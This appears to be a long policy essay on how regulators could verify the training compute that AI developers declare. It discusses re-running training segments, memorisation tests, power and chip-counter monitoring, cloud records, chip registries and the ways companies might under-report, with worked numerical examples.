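In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a design from June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate the overhead of exact repeatability at 1.6–8.2%, based on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. Even a 1.6% overhead would use 115,000 of the invented company's chip-hours, while re-running ten of its segments would use only 72,000, or 100 chips for a month. An exact match would remove any dispute over tolerances, but a regulator looking mainly for large omissions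 could reasonably do without it at first.

### Developers who claim too little

Proof-of-learning is meant to catch people who claim work they didn't do. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold worries instead that developers will under-report their work, and a successful re-run is much weaker evidence against that. Xia and colleagues state that passing their audit shows that the checked parts agree with the records, but not how much compute the developer spent.

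A company could train for two months but hand over only the second month's log, presenting the first checkpoint in that log as a new model. Every re-run would still match the log. Auditors can test for this because a new model's weights are random numbers from a known distribution, and training soon changes them. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, a standard statistical test could distinguish a network in training from a new one after an average of seven steps in one case and one step in the other.

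That test is loose enough for a determined forger to get around. Choi and colleagues would therefore calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so that the developer can't choose them. Shavit proposes a similar rule to stop developers from reporting one long run as several shorter ones, which they might do to keep each run below the threshold. Some developers legitimately start from an existing model, and Jia and colleagues would require that model to come with its own proof.

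A company can also hide training inside a segment by using more data than it lists. The model would still contain memorised traces of all the listed data, so the log would look complete. But if the auditors picked that segment and re-ran it with only the listed data, they would end up with different weights.

### Ten re-runs out of 1,000

If 250 of the company's 1,000 segments are false and the auditors re-run ten at random, the first has a 750 in 1,000 chance of being accurate. If it is, the second has a 749 in 999 chance, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 6% chance that all ten are accurate, so the auditors have a 94% chance of finding at least one false segment. That chance drops to about 10% if ten segments are false, and to 1% if only one is false because the company omitted training between just two checkpoints.

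The last column of the table applies the deterrence condition from the previous section. It assumes that the regulator audits every declaration and that a re-run always exposes a false segment.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance that ten random re-runs find one | Re-runs needed for a 90% chance | Penalty must exceed the gain by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 94% | 8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10% | 205 | 10 |
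| 1 | 1% | 900 | 100 |

Re-running more segments is a poor way to handle the cases in the last two rows. To have a 90% chance of finding the single false segment, the auditors would have to repeat 90% of the training. They need a way to check every segment, even if only superficially.

### Cheap tests that choose the segments

Choi and colleagues found a way to check whether a developer trained a model on the data it declared. Language models briefly memorise their most recent training data, so they predict text from the latest segment of training unusually well until the effect fades. Auditors can take 1% of the data that the developer lists for a segment and measure how well the model predicts it before and after that segment. If the improvement is no greater than on text the model was never trained on, the developer probably didn't use the listed data.

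Testing every segment this way takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, in addition to any re-runs. For the invented company, that is 94 chip-hours per segment, compared with 7,200 for a re-run. The experiments were small, though. The main one used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and 18 segments, and the largest model tested had a billion parameters. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker towards the end of training.

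The memorisation test is good at finding data that the developer listed but didn't train on. It can't find extra data, because the auditors don't know what to test for, and extra training matters most for a compute threshold. Measuring how far the weights moved between one checkpoint and the next is simpler and helps detect extra data. Choi and colleagues secretly added training data to a single segment of a GPT-2 run, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more as computer code. In both cases the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and a re-run confirmed the problem. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments could escape detection.

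A small amount of hidden training may not matter much to a regulator. To hide 10^24 FLOP in one segment, the hypothetical company would have to fit in about 110 segments' worth of extra training. The weights would probably jump, and the segment would last more than three days instead of 43 minutes, unless the company used undeclared chips. If the company had to send each hash as it saved the checkpoint, the regulator would have its own record of the delay. If the company instead spread the extra training evenly, it would add 11% to every segment, and the first re-run would probably expose it. So when the omission is large, a single false segment should be the easiest kind to find with tests that need little compute, even though random re-runs almost always miss it.

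Suppose ten segments are false, and the low-compute tests flag 30 segments, including eight of the false ones. The auditors re-run five of the flagged segments and five of the others, all drawn at random. Their chance of finding a false one is about 82%, compared with 10% if they ignored the tests and drew all ten from the whole run. If the tests flag none of the false segments, the chance drops to 5%, which is worse than ignoring the tests.

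Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by unusual changes in the reported loss and by the size of the weight updates, then concentrated the re-runs on the top 15%. This top group contained 9 of 15 altered steps in runs where they had raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, but only 1 of 15 where they had skipped updates. With enough re-runs for a 90% chance of picking an altered step, the ranking reduced audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with a raised learning rate and increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates.

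They worked out the number of re-runs from the known answers, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Their ranking also relied on figures reported by the audited party, who could smooth them. Auditors can avoid part of that problem by making their own measurements from the committed checkpoints, as in the memorisation test.

The regulator should therefore use tests that need little compute to choose most of the re-runs, which need much more, and choose the rest at random. Shavit adds that a regulator can keep some of its tests secret, since developers have to commit to their records before they know how anyone will check them. He compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

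### Letting the chips keep a record

All these tests start from checkpoints that the developer chose to save. Shavit proposes a second record that the developer doesn't write. Software built into each AI chip would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory at occasional random moments and store a hash of it. The developer would later have to produce a training log that leads to those exact weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to read the hashes and look for tampering, and governments would track chip sales so that inspectors knew which chips existed.

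Inspecting a sample of chips is the closest equivalent to the toll antenna in the research on compute. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 770 a year to have a 90% chance of catching any run of around 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. For an owner of 1,000 chips, they would have to examine only seven a year, because a run of that size would occupy a much larger share of the chips. The calculation assumes that each chip saves a copy of the model every ten days on average. Strictly speaking, it covers only runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because a chip is unlikely to have saved a copy just after the model crossed it.

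Shavit presented a design and a list of open problems but did not build the system. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The built-in software would also have to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no straightforward way to do that. He would exempt some chips until someone finds a way, so the scheme could clear only the chips that the owner agreed to have monitored.

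### Who may hold the weights

To re-run a segment, auditors need the code, the data, and the checkpoints at both ends. Choi and colleagues assumed that the developer could trust the verifier with all of these, but a company that has spent $100 million on a model won't want to share them. Re-running only a few segments doesn't reduce the risk much, because a checkpoint from late in the run is nearly the finished model. It may also be more dangerous than the finished model, since it lacks the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

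Sending checkpoints to a regulator's data centre would create another place to steal them from. Letting the developer do the re-runs on its own machines avoids that, but the auditors then have to trust results from computers the developer controls. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both parties have examined and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the regulator only hashes. Later it loads the matching files onto the cluster, where the agreed tests run, and the regulator learns whether the training run passed without seeing the data.

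Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order", though they have rival states in mind. A company and its own regulator have a much easier task, because a court can punish either of them for a breach. The regulator could own and seal the cluster but keep it in the developer's building, so that the weights never left the premises. Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology, and an auditor who can visit the cluster has less need for elaborate cryptography.

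Getting the hardware may be harder than maintaining secrecy. If a developer trains on chips of its own design, a regulator may be unable to buy any. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could then rerun the chosen segment itself, saving checkpoints much closer together. The auditors could test those checkpoints in the same way, repeating the process until the remaining pieces were small enough to rerun on their own equipment. For the invented company, a single step would take 100 chips of the original type about four minutes.

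Storage is a smaller problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies would take up 810 terabytes. An exact re-run also needs the optimiser's state, the running averages that determine the size of each update, which makes the files several times larger. *SciCheck* saves space by drawing the sample after each pass through the data, so the scientist can delete everything the verifier didn't pick. Frontier developers often go through most of their data only once, so they would need a daily or weekly draw instead. But a regulator that lets developers delete the rest can't check it if a whistleblower comes forward later.

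### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it had followed a certain training procedure, from certain data to certain weights, while keeping the data and weights secret. *SciCheck* and the other re-run schemes can't offer this secrecy. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the procedure itself usually stays visible, and most early work dealt with simple models such as decision trees.

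The obstacle is that the proof is slow and expensive to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image-recognition network. At that speed, a million steps would take 28 years. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

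Liang and colleagues avoid that overhead by proving a finished model's performance instead of its training. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts that text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to verify. The proof can't be used to check training compute, because it is the same however long the training took. But if regulators adopted perplexity as a yardstick, an auditor could use the proof to confirm a developer's score without access to the weights.

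Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof can take about 100,000 times less computation if it checks results instead of repeating the whole calculation. Their proof would also cover the arithmetic the chips did, whereas earlier systems convert the model to a different kind of arithmetic and so prove a slightly different calculation. In their design, the developer commits to hashes of intermediate results during training, and a device on the network independently records what the machines send one another. The auditor later picks a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips, and the proof shows that a random sample of the resulting numbers is correct and matches the earlier hashes. If an error affects at least 1% of the resulting numbers, a sample of 4,605 has about a one in 10^20 chance of missing it. The design still relies on spot checks, but it checks single numbers instead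 of whole segments.

The system would also keep a running count of FLOP, with a maximum the developer declares in advance. Each proof would add the latest step's FLOP to the count and fail if the total passed the maximum, which is almost exactly what a regulator with a compute threshold would want. The system would add an estimated 2–10% to the cost of training, and a working prototype is an estimated 36 months away.

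That schedule looks optimistic. They list 13 open problems, the riskiest of which is a proof of the backward pass (the part of each step that works out how to adjust the weights) for a model with at least a million parameters. They say that failure on this problem could force them to redesign the whole protocol. The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, which all matter for current models. The count would also include only the steps in the declared run, so a company could stay under its maximum there and do the rest of the training on other chips.

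## Checking the figure with evidence from outside the developer

A toll operator has its own cameras, but an auditor who works from training logs has only what the developer recorded. The auditor needs a second figure from somebody else, just as a tax authority can check a worker's declared income against the wages the employer reports.

### Cloud bills

Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they already record which chips a customer used, how many and for how long. They also keep data on how the chips were networked and how much power they drew. Ansari judges that regulators could use these records today.

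If the invented company rented its 10,000 chips, the bill would show 7.2 million chip-hours, enough for 2.6 × 10^25 operations at peak speed. Language-model training usually achieves 20–60% of the peak, according to Erben and colleagues, so the true total would be between 5.2 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25. The EU threshold is in the middle of that range, so the bill can't show whether a declared 9.0 × 10^24 is true. It would expose a much bigger lie. If the bill showed 30 million chip-hours, the declared run would account for only 8% of what the chips could do, and the company would have to explain what they did the rest of the time.

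A developer might have a good explanation for renting more computing than it declared for training, since developers also rent chips for experiments and for serving customers. The cloud company can help separate these uses. Erben and colleagues suggest treating tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, rented for long enough, as evidence of a large training run. Ansari cites software that recognised training from cluster data with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody had systematically tested it on customers disguising their work.

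A cloud company has less reason than the developer to lie about the total compute used, but it may not be neutral. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A developer can also rent from several companies, in which case each company's records cover only part of the total.

Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand cloud records, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. As a fallback, they suggest that developers request their own cloud records and submit them as proof. This may work because once most developers do it, the regulator can reasonably ask the others why they don't. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the developer notifies an authority before training and the cloud company confirms the notification before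 releasing the chips.

None of this works for a developer that owns its data centres, because the usage records are then the developer's own. Google trains on its own chips in its own buildings, and xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis. A registry of chip sales could at least show the regulator how many chips such a company has, but the regulator needs some physical measurement to find out how heavily those chips were used.

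### Electricity

A power utility can measure a data centre's consumption independently, whereas the developer supplies the energy figure in the AI Act's technical documentation.

To convert energy into operations, the regulator has to know how much energy an operation takes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. With 16-bit numbers, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the values the chip was multiplying. Five gigawatt-hours delivered to the chips would therefore be enough for between 8.2 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Across all the number formats they tried, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold.

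They then worked out how much undeclared computing an operator could do without drawing more power than an honest one might. They expressed it as a share of everything the chip could have done in the same period in the declared number format:

| What the verifier has | Most undeclared work it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| A power meter and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also a re-run of the declared work on its own chips, at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
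| Also the assumption that any hidden work resembles language-model computation on a warm chip | 0.059 |

The first share exceeds 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format. These shares are theoretical ceilings. In an actual test with only the meter and the declared format, Kimpson and colleagues hid a share of 0.41.

An auditor who re-runs segments of training could also measure their energy use, so the second row looks attainable. However, nobody has a deployable way to learn the clock speed independently, and without it the re-run gains almost nothing. Even the last row leaves a problem, because if the same share held for the invented company's chips, 0.059 would be 1.5 × 10^24 operations, enough to lift a declared 9.0 × 10^24 over the threshold.

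Electricity use is better evidence of when a company was training. During training, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and a short pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm through a meter on the whole building. The software detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding them, with a false alarm rate of 1%. When the operator used the most effective concealment tested, it detected at least 87% of runs within a day. The data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger the software.

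*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used 23.4 hours of real measurements from a coil that senses the current supplied to a chip. The monitor learned what the current looks like when the chip is idle or answering users, then flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches in which the chip was training. But it can miss hidden training if the operator corrupts the recording it learns from, so the regulator would have to supervise that recording.

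The two monitors could confirm the dates of a declared run, though neither counts operations. A company that trained for 60 days could not then easily report only 30. This check is useful because running time is one of the four numbers in the hardware estimate.

### An experiment with two V100s

In 2026 a researcher tried to estimate the FLOP total of training runs from three signals that software recorded during each run: the chips' power draw, how busy their memory was and how much data passed between them. The researcher trained small language models on two Nvidia V100 chips joined by a fast link, in 88 settings that differed in the models' width and depth, the length of the text and the amount of data per step, among other things. A separate software counter calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices the chips multiplied.

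The simplest version of the estimator used only power:

C ≈ (E − P × t) / e

E is the energy the chips used above their idle level, P is a fixed overhead in watts, t is the running time, and e is the energy per operation. The researcher fitted P and e on two-thirds of the settings and tested the formula on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

The median error was 12.9%. Adding the memory and link signals to the formula raised it to 15.1%. A small neural network that used all three signals, along with the running time and some ratios between them, reduced the error to 10.4%. Workloads built to mislead the estimator raised the median error to about 25%.

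This is a good result for such a simple method, and it doesn't contradict the twofold range on the A100. The A100 used the least energy per operation when multiplying zeros, which no developer would do for a month, and energy per operation varies less in ordinary training.

Still, the two chips are far slower than a frontier cluster. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, lists a V100 at 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an H100 at 989 trillion. The invented company's 10,000 H100s are therefore about 40,000 times as fast as the pair of V100s. At peak speed, the pair would need about 1,270 years to reach the EU threshold.

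The workloads were simpler too. All of them used 16-bit numbers, whereas large runs now mix number formats. On the A100, the choice of format alone changed the energy per operation more than 13-fold. Two chips on one link also spend far less time waiting for each other than thousands do.

Measuring 10,000 chips might help, because random errors on individual chips would tend to cancel out. But an estimator that used the wrong energy per operation for a particular model would be wrong on every chip throughout the run, and monitoring for longer wouldn't correct it. The regulator would need to calibrate the estimator on that model, for example during a re-run.

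Another limitation is that the researcher read the signals from the chips' own sensors through Nvidia's software, which the developer would control in a real data centre. An inspector's meter on the power cable would be independent, but it would also measure power losses and cooling that the chip's sensor leaves out.

### Counters on the chips

AI chips contain counters that engineers use to find wasted capacity. Pedersen and colleagues multiply two readings: the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are busy, and the clock speed as a share of its maximum. The product is a measure of utilisation that doesn't depend on the developer's parameter or token counts.

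Pedersen and colleagues compared the counters with the utilisation that training software reported for 608 jobs on H100s. The two differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and the worst cases led them to two errors in the software. In one job, on 288 chips, the software reported 54% and the counters 26%. The software had used too large a width for parts of a mixture-of-experts model and so overstated the operations about threefold. That developer would have declared far too much compute, and a similar error in the other direction would lead an honest company to declare a figure below a threshold it had crossed.

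After the correction, the software's figure fell to 18%, well below the counters' 26%. Some gap is normal because the counters record all the work the matrix units do, including padding and repeated calculations that a declared total may leave out. On a much larger job, with 6,144 newer chips and 711 hours of training, the two figures agreed to within one percentage point on average. For a run at 40% utilisation, one point is an error of 2.5% in the total, far smaller than anyone has achieved by measuring power.

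A regulator that wants to catch honest mistakes should ask for counter readings first. The readings are weak protection against fraud, because whoever runs the servers can alter them on the way to the auditor. Ansari notes that the manufacturers designed the counters for debugging and that the counters are accessible through the chip's firmware. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company might collect the readings instead.

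### Chips that sign their own records

One way to make the readings trustworthy is to have the hardware sign them. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor". This processor would handle all data and instructions going to and from the chip, keep a record of the work, and sign the record with a secret key stored inside the enclosure. Anyone could check the signature, but forging one would require the key. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the key, and the processor could then no longer sign anything.

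The processors on thousands of chips could then combine their records into one signed statement, for example that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The regulator wouldn't learn the exact total or anything about the model's design. This would be better evidence than a toll-lane camera provides, because the processors would measure the declared quantity directly and an obstruction couldn't hide any of it.

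It would cover only chips that had the device. Somebody would also have to turn the legal counting rule into software. A processor can count operations, but it can't distinguish a failed experiment, which the Commission excludes, from a source of training data, so the developer would have to label the work and auditors check the labels.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early ones may have to compromise on security. In April 2026 Ansari listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still lack a working prototype, and cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread enough. On that estimate, if chipmakers began now, the chips would be widespread enough some time between 2032 and 2034. Nobody has published how much routing everything through a second processor would slow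 a chip down. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

The most pessimistic estimates concern rival states, which could spend a great deal on breaking into an enclosure. A company that answers to a regulator is an easier case, because a seal that shows tampering may be enough if the law punishes the company for breaking it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider alternatives to new chips, including retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware or software alone. The UN board's brief mentions power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and authenticate their own readings. These could go into existing data centres, but estimating operations from energy use would be as difficult with these power meters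 as with any others.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can supply evidence that no meter can, such as the internal budget that would show a false declaration was deliberate. Employees also know which jobs the company left out and why, so they can tell auditors which part of the log to re-run.

Erben and colleagues would protect whistleblowers at cloud companies as well as at developers. They leave open whether the EU's general whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to breaches of its rules, is enough for this purpose.

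A large training run involves many people. If 50 of them knew that the figure was false and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. This assumes that they decide independently, which is doubtful in a company where everyone owns shares and has signed the same confidentiality agreement. A company can also limit how many people know the total. The regulator can't arrange for a whistleblower to come forward, so it shouldn't reduce its audits in the hope that one will, or treat the absence of a report as evidence that a figure is true.

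Some informants are mistaken or have a grudge, so auditors need to check what they provide. If the developer had to submit hashes of its files during training, auditors can compare the hash of a leaked checkpoint or log with those, and a match proves that the file is genuine. An internal email has no such hash, so auditors would have to confirm it some other way.

### When two estimates disagree

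Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator add its own estimate, for example from energy use, to the developer's two. A developer that cheated would then have to make several kinds of evidence agree. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, and note that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses.

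A tenfold tolerance is much too lenient near a threshold. A developer could use 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP for a run, nearly nine times the European threshold, declare 9.0 × 10^24, and still be within the tolerance.

They also suggest inferring compute from how well the finished model performs. This requires only that the developer provide access to the model, and it could serve as a spot check on models declared well below the threshold. But better algorithms also improve performance, so they can be mistaken for extra compute. At the rate of improvement cited earlier, a doubling every nine months, a developer whose methods were a year ahead would appear to have used two and a half times as much compute as it actually did. An unusually good model is therefore little more than a reason to ask questions.

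Suppose the invented company has declared 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the regulator's outside estimate is 1.2 × 10^25. Whether this gap justifies a full audit depends on the outside estimate's stated error, and on whether that error is a maximum or a median. The V100 results are medians, so half of those estimates were off by more than the stated error.

| | 10% error | 25% error |
|---|---|---|
| True total, if it must be within this margin of the estimate | 1.08–1.32 × 10^25 | 0.90–1.50 × 10^25 |
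| Chance of an estimate this high for a true 9.0 × 10^24, if the error is a median | About 1 in 80 | Nearly 1 in 5 |

The second row assumes that errors follow a bell curve centred on the true total. With 15 honest developers and one estimate each a year, a 1-in-80 chance of a false alarm would cause about one needless audit every five years, which is reasonable. A chance of nearly 1 in 5 would cause almost three a year, and the companies would soon lose patience with the regulator.

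With a 10% error, the gap justifies a full audit, but the auditors should first ask whether the company repeated calculations to save memory. The outside estimate includes everything the chips did, while the Commission lets developers leave those repeated calculations out. A company that repeated the whole forward pass, the part of each step in which the model makes its predictions, would do eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. For this model that comes to exactly 1.2 × 10^25, and the declared 9.0 × 10^24 would be correct. If the company listed that exclusion in its declaration, the auditors only need to re-run a single step to confirm it. If the company can't explain the gap, they should go through the full log.

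If the error is 25%, the regulator should first ask for the exclusions and counter readings and look for a second outside estimate. It should also ask why the error is so large. If the method is poor, the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the 25% comes from tests with misleading workloads, it is a weaker excuse for the company, because a developer trying to mislead the regulator would aim to push the estimate down. The true total would then probably be above 1.2 × 10^25.

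If a second estimate with the same 25% error also came out at 1.2 × 10^25 or more, an honest company would have had about a 1 in 30 chance of getting both results, which would justify the full audit. This holds only if the two estimates can't share a mistake, which is probably true of a cloud bill and a power reading. Two calculations that take the energy per operation from the same calibration could share an error even if they agreed closely.

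The gap matters much less for a model far from the threshold. If the company had declared 3 × 10^25 and the outside estimate were 4 × 10^25, the ratio would be the same, but the company would already have the full set of duties, so a letter asking it to correct the figure would usually be enough.

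## Finding training runs that were never declared

Even strict audits of declared runs can't catch a company that declares nothing. Training runs have no equivalent of the roadside cameras that record cars in a toll lane, so a regulator has to work out who owns enough chips to train a large model, and then what those chips were used for.

### Accurate declarations and complete ones

Baker and colleagues distinguish between whether declarations are accurate, meaning that developers did the work they declared, and whether they are complete, meaning that no large use of computing is missing from them. Re-running segments of a declared run helps check only accuracy. To check completeness, the regulator has to rule out both undeclared work on the chips it knows about and large clusters it doesn't know about.

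A company that wants to avoid the rules will pick whichever method is least likely to get it caught. Suppose audits would expose 80% of false declarations, but the regulator would notice only 10% of undeclared runs. The company would not declare the run, and the penalty needed to deter it would rise from 1.25 times to ten times what it gains by breaking the rules. Better log audits wouldn't lower that penalty, because they only check runs that were declared.

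The company could also combine methods, doing 6 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work in a known data centre and another 6 × 10^24 at a secret one. Each amount is below the EU threshold, but the total is above it. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer, for example by designing each check to detect anything over half the threshold.

Erben and colleagues would identify everyone with enough computing power and then check whether any of them has released a model in the EU without notifying the Commission. Such a model is a little like a car without a tag in a toll lane. This check would miss a model that a company keeps for its own use.

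### Lists of clusters and chips

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set the reporting limit for clusters at a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. That is far too high for enforcing the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which a cluster just under the limit could reach in three days at 40% utilisation.

A better limit depends on how long a developer would wait. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) put a typical frontier run at about 100 days and assume that no developer would accept more than about 18 months, because competitors would overtake the model. At 40% utilisation, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s in 100 days, or 530 in 18 months. A list meant to support that threshold should therefore start at clusters of a few hundred chips, or a few thousand at most.

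Most of the largest owners are easy to find. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Erben and colleagues would identify the other owners from company announcements, mandatory reports of large clusters, and chip vendors' sales records. But these owners rent out many of their chips, so the regulator also needs the names of large cloud customers. Banks already have to identify their customers and, when a customer is a company, the people who ultimately own it. A similar rule for cloud companies would make it harder to rent chips through a shell company.

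Public information still leaves many chips untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, but that about a million chips might stay unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters the size of the invented company's. Even when a chip's owner is known, the regulator may not know which building the chip is in.

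Tracking new chips from the factory would be more reliable. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, so a regulator could record almost every AI chip when it is made if these companies cooperated. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across many small sites. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres.

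The millions of chips already sold are harder to register, because their owners would have to come forward or the regulator would have to trace them through old sales records. This problem should shrink as those chips wear out or become too slow to be worth running.

### Counting the chips on site

A registry is itself a set of declarations, and inspectors can spot-check it. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if owners let inspectors in. The inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

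The inspectors needn't examine every chip. They can draw serial numbers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips, which is nearly as simple as looking into a car. Few other checks on compute are this simple. If an owner has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere, a random draw of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If the owner has moved only 1,000, the inspectors need to draw about 300 for a 95% chance.

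The serial numbers must be hard to fake, or the owner could relabel other chips to replace the missing ones. The owner might also have unregistered chips on the premises, which spot checks drawn from the registry would miss. Baker and colleagues propose a method used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their plans, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. In a data centre, inspectors would also look for power cables that bypass the meter.

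### Compute accounting

Once the regulator knows which chips a company has, it can investigate how they were used. In compute accounting, auditors estimate all the work a data centre could have done in a period and subtract the declared work they have verified. If the remainder is too small for a training run above the threshold, the data centre can't have hosted an undeclared one.

A cluster of about 9,650 H100s could do 7.5 × 10^25 operations in a 90-day quarter at peak speed with 16-bit numbers, or 3 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. If the company has declared 2.2 × 10^25 operations and auditors have verified them, the remainder at 40% utilisation is 8 × 10^24. That is below the EU threshold, so the company appears not to have hidden a run above it.

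That conclusion depends on the 40%:

| Assumed utilisation | Possible supply (FLOP) | Left after declared work (FLOP) | Room for a hidden run above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.4 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 3.0 × 10^25 | 0.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 45% | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 60% | 4.5 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

The conclusion changes at 42.7%, less than three percentage points above the figure the auditors assumed. The usual range is 20–60%, so an auditor can reach either conclusion depending on the figure they pick.

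The auditors can do better if they measure the utilisation of the declared work, for example from the chips' counters. If it really was 40%, the declared work took up 73% of the chip-hours, and a hidden run would have to fit into the other 27%. With 16-bit numbers, the hidden run would need 50% utilisation to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is achievable but harder to reach than 42.7%.

The chips have a higher peak speed with 8-bit numbers, and the hidden run would need only 25% of it. The auditors therefore can't clear the company by arithmetic alone and have to ask what happened in the remaining 5.6 million chip-hours. To rule out even an 8-bit run at 50% utilisation, the company must account for at least half of those hours, perhaps as repairs, experiments or answering customers' requests, and the auditors would have to check these explanations. A power meter could help. Kimpson and colleagues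 designed a power monitor to detect training at a site whose owner has declared only the running of finished models.

Baker and colleagues more cautiously assume a high utilisation, so that a company can't gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than the auditors expected. But if auditors assumed 60%, the declared work would account for only 49% of the chip-hours. An honest company that achieved 40% would have to explain the rest, even though its chips spent much of that time on declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation known from similar clusters, or helping the company become more efficient, though the second seems a lot to ask of a regulator.

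Quarterly accounts can also miss a run that continues from one quarter into the next. A remainder of 8 × 10^24 in each of two quarters adds up to 1.6 × 10^25. The regulator should therefore add up the remainders over the longest run it considers plausible. To rule out an 18-month run above the EU threshold, the remainder would have to stay below about 1.7 × 10^24 a quarter, or 6% of what the cluster could supply, and few companies could explain their chip-hours that precisely.

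The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much easier to police on this cluster. Even if the company spent the whole remainder on one hidden run for 18 months, it would reach 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, less than half the threshold. But compute accounting gets harder as clusters grow. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 10^25 FLOP is about 3% of a quarter's supply, and a utilisation estimate could easily be off by that much.

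### Runs spread over several sites or providers

A company can also split a run into small parts. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank deposit into amounts too small for the bank to report. Suppose a company wants to do 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training. It could rent chips from one cloud provider for the first 8 × 10^24 FLOP, save the partly trained model, and continue with a second provider and then a third, so that none of the three hosts a run above 10^25 FLOP.

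The company could instead use all three at once. Each would train a copy of the model on different data, and the copies would occasionally exchange updates. This is technically harder. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used about 500 times less communication than standard training, but they involved models of up to a billion parameters and only four servers with eight chips each.

Seferis and Fist argue that a regulator could probably detect both methods if the cloud companies identified their customers and reported large jobs to a central body, using customer codes instead of names. The central body could then add up the three jobs and look for signs of a handover, such as a model-sized file leaving one account shortly before a similar one arrives in another.

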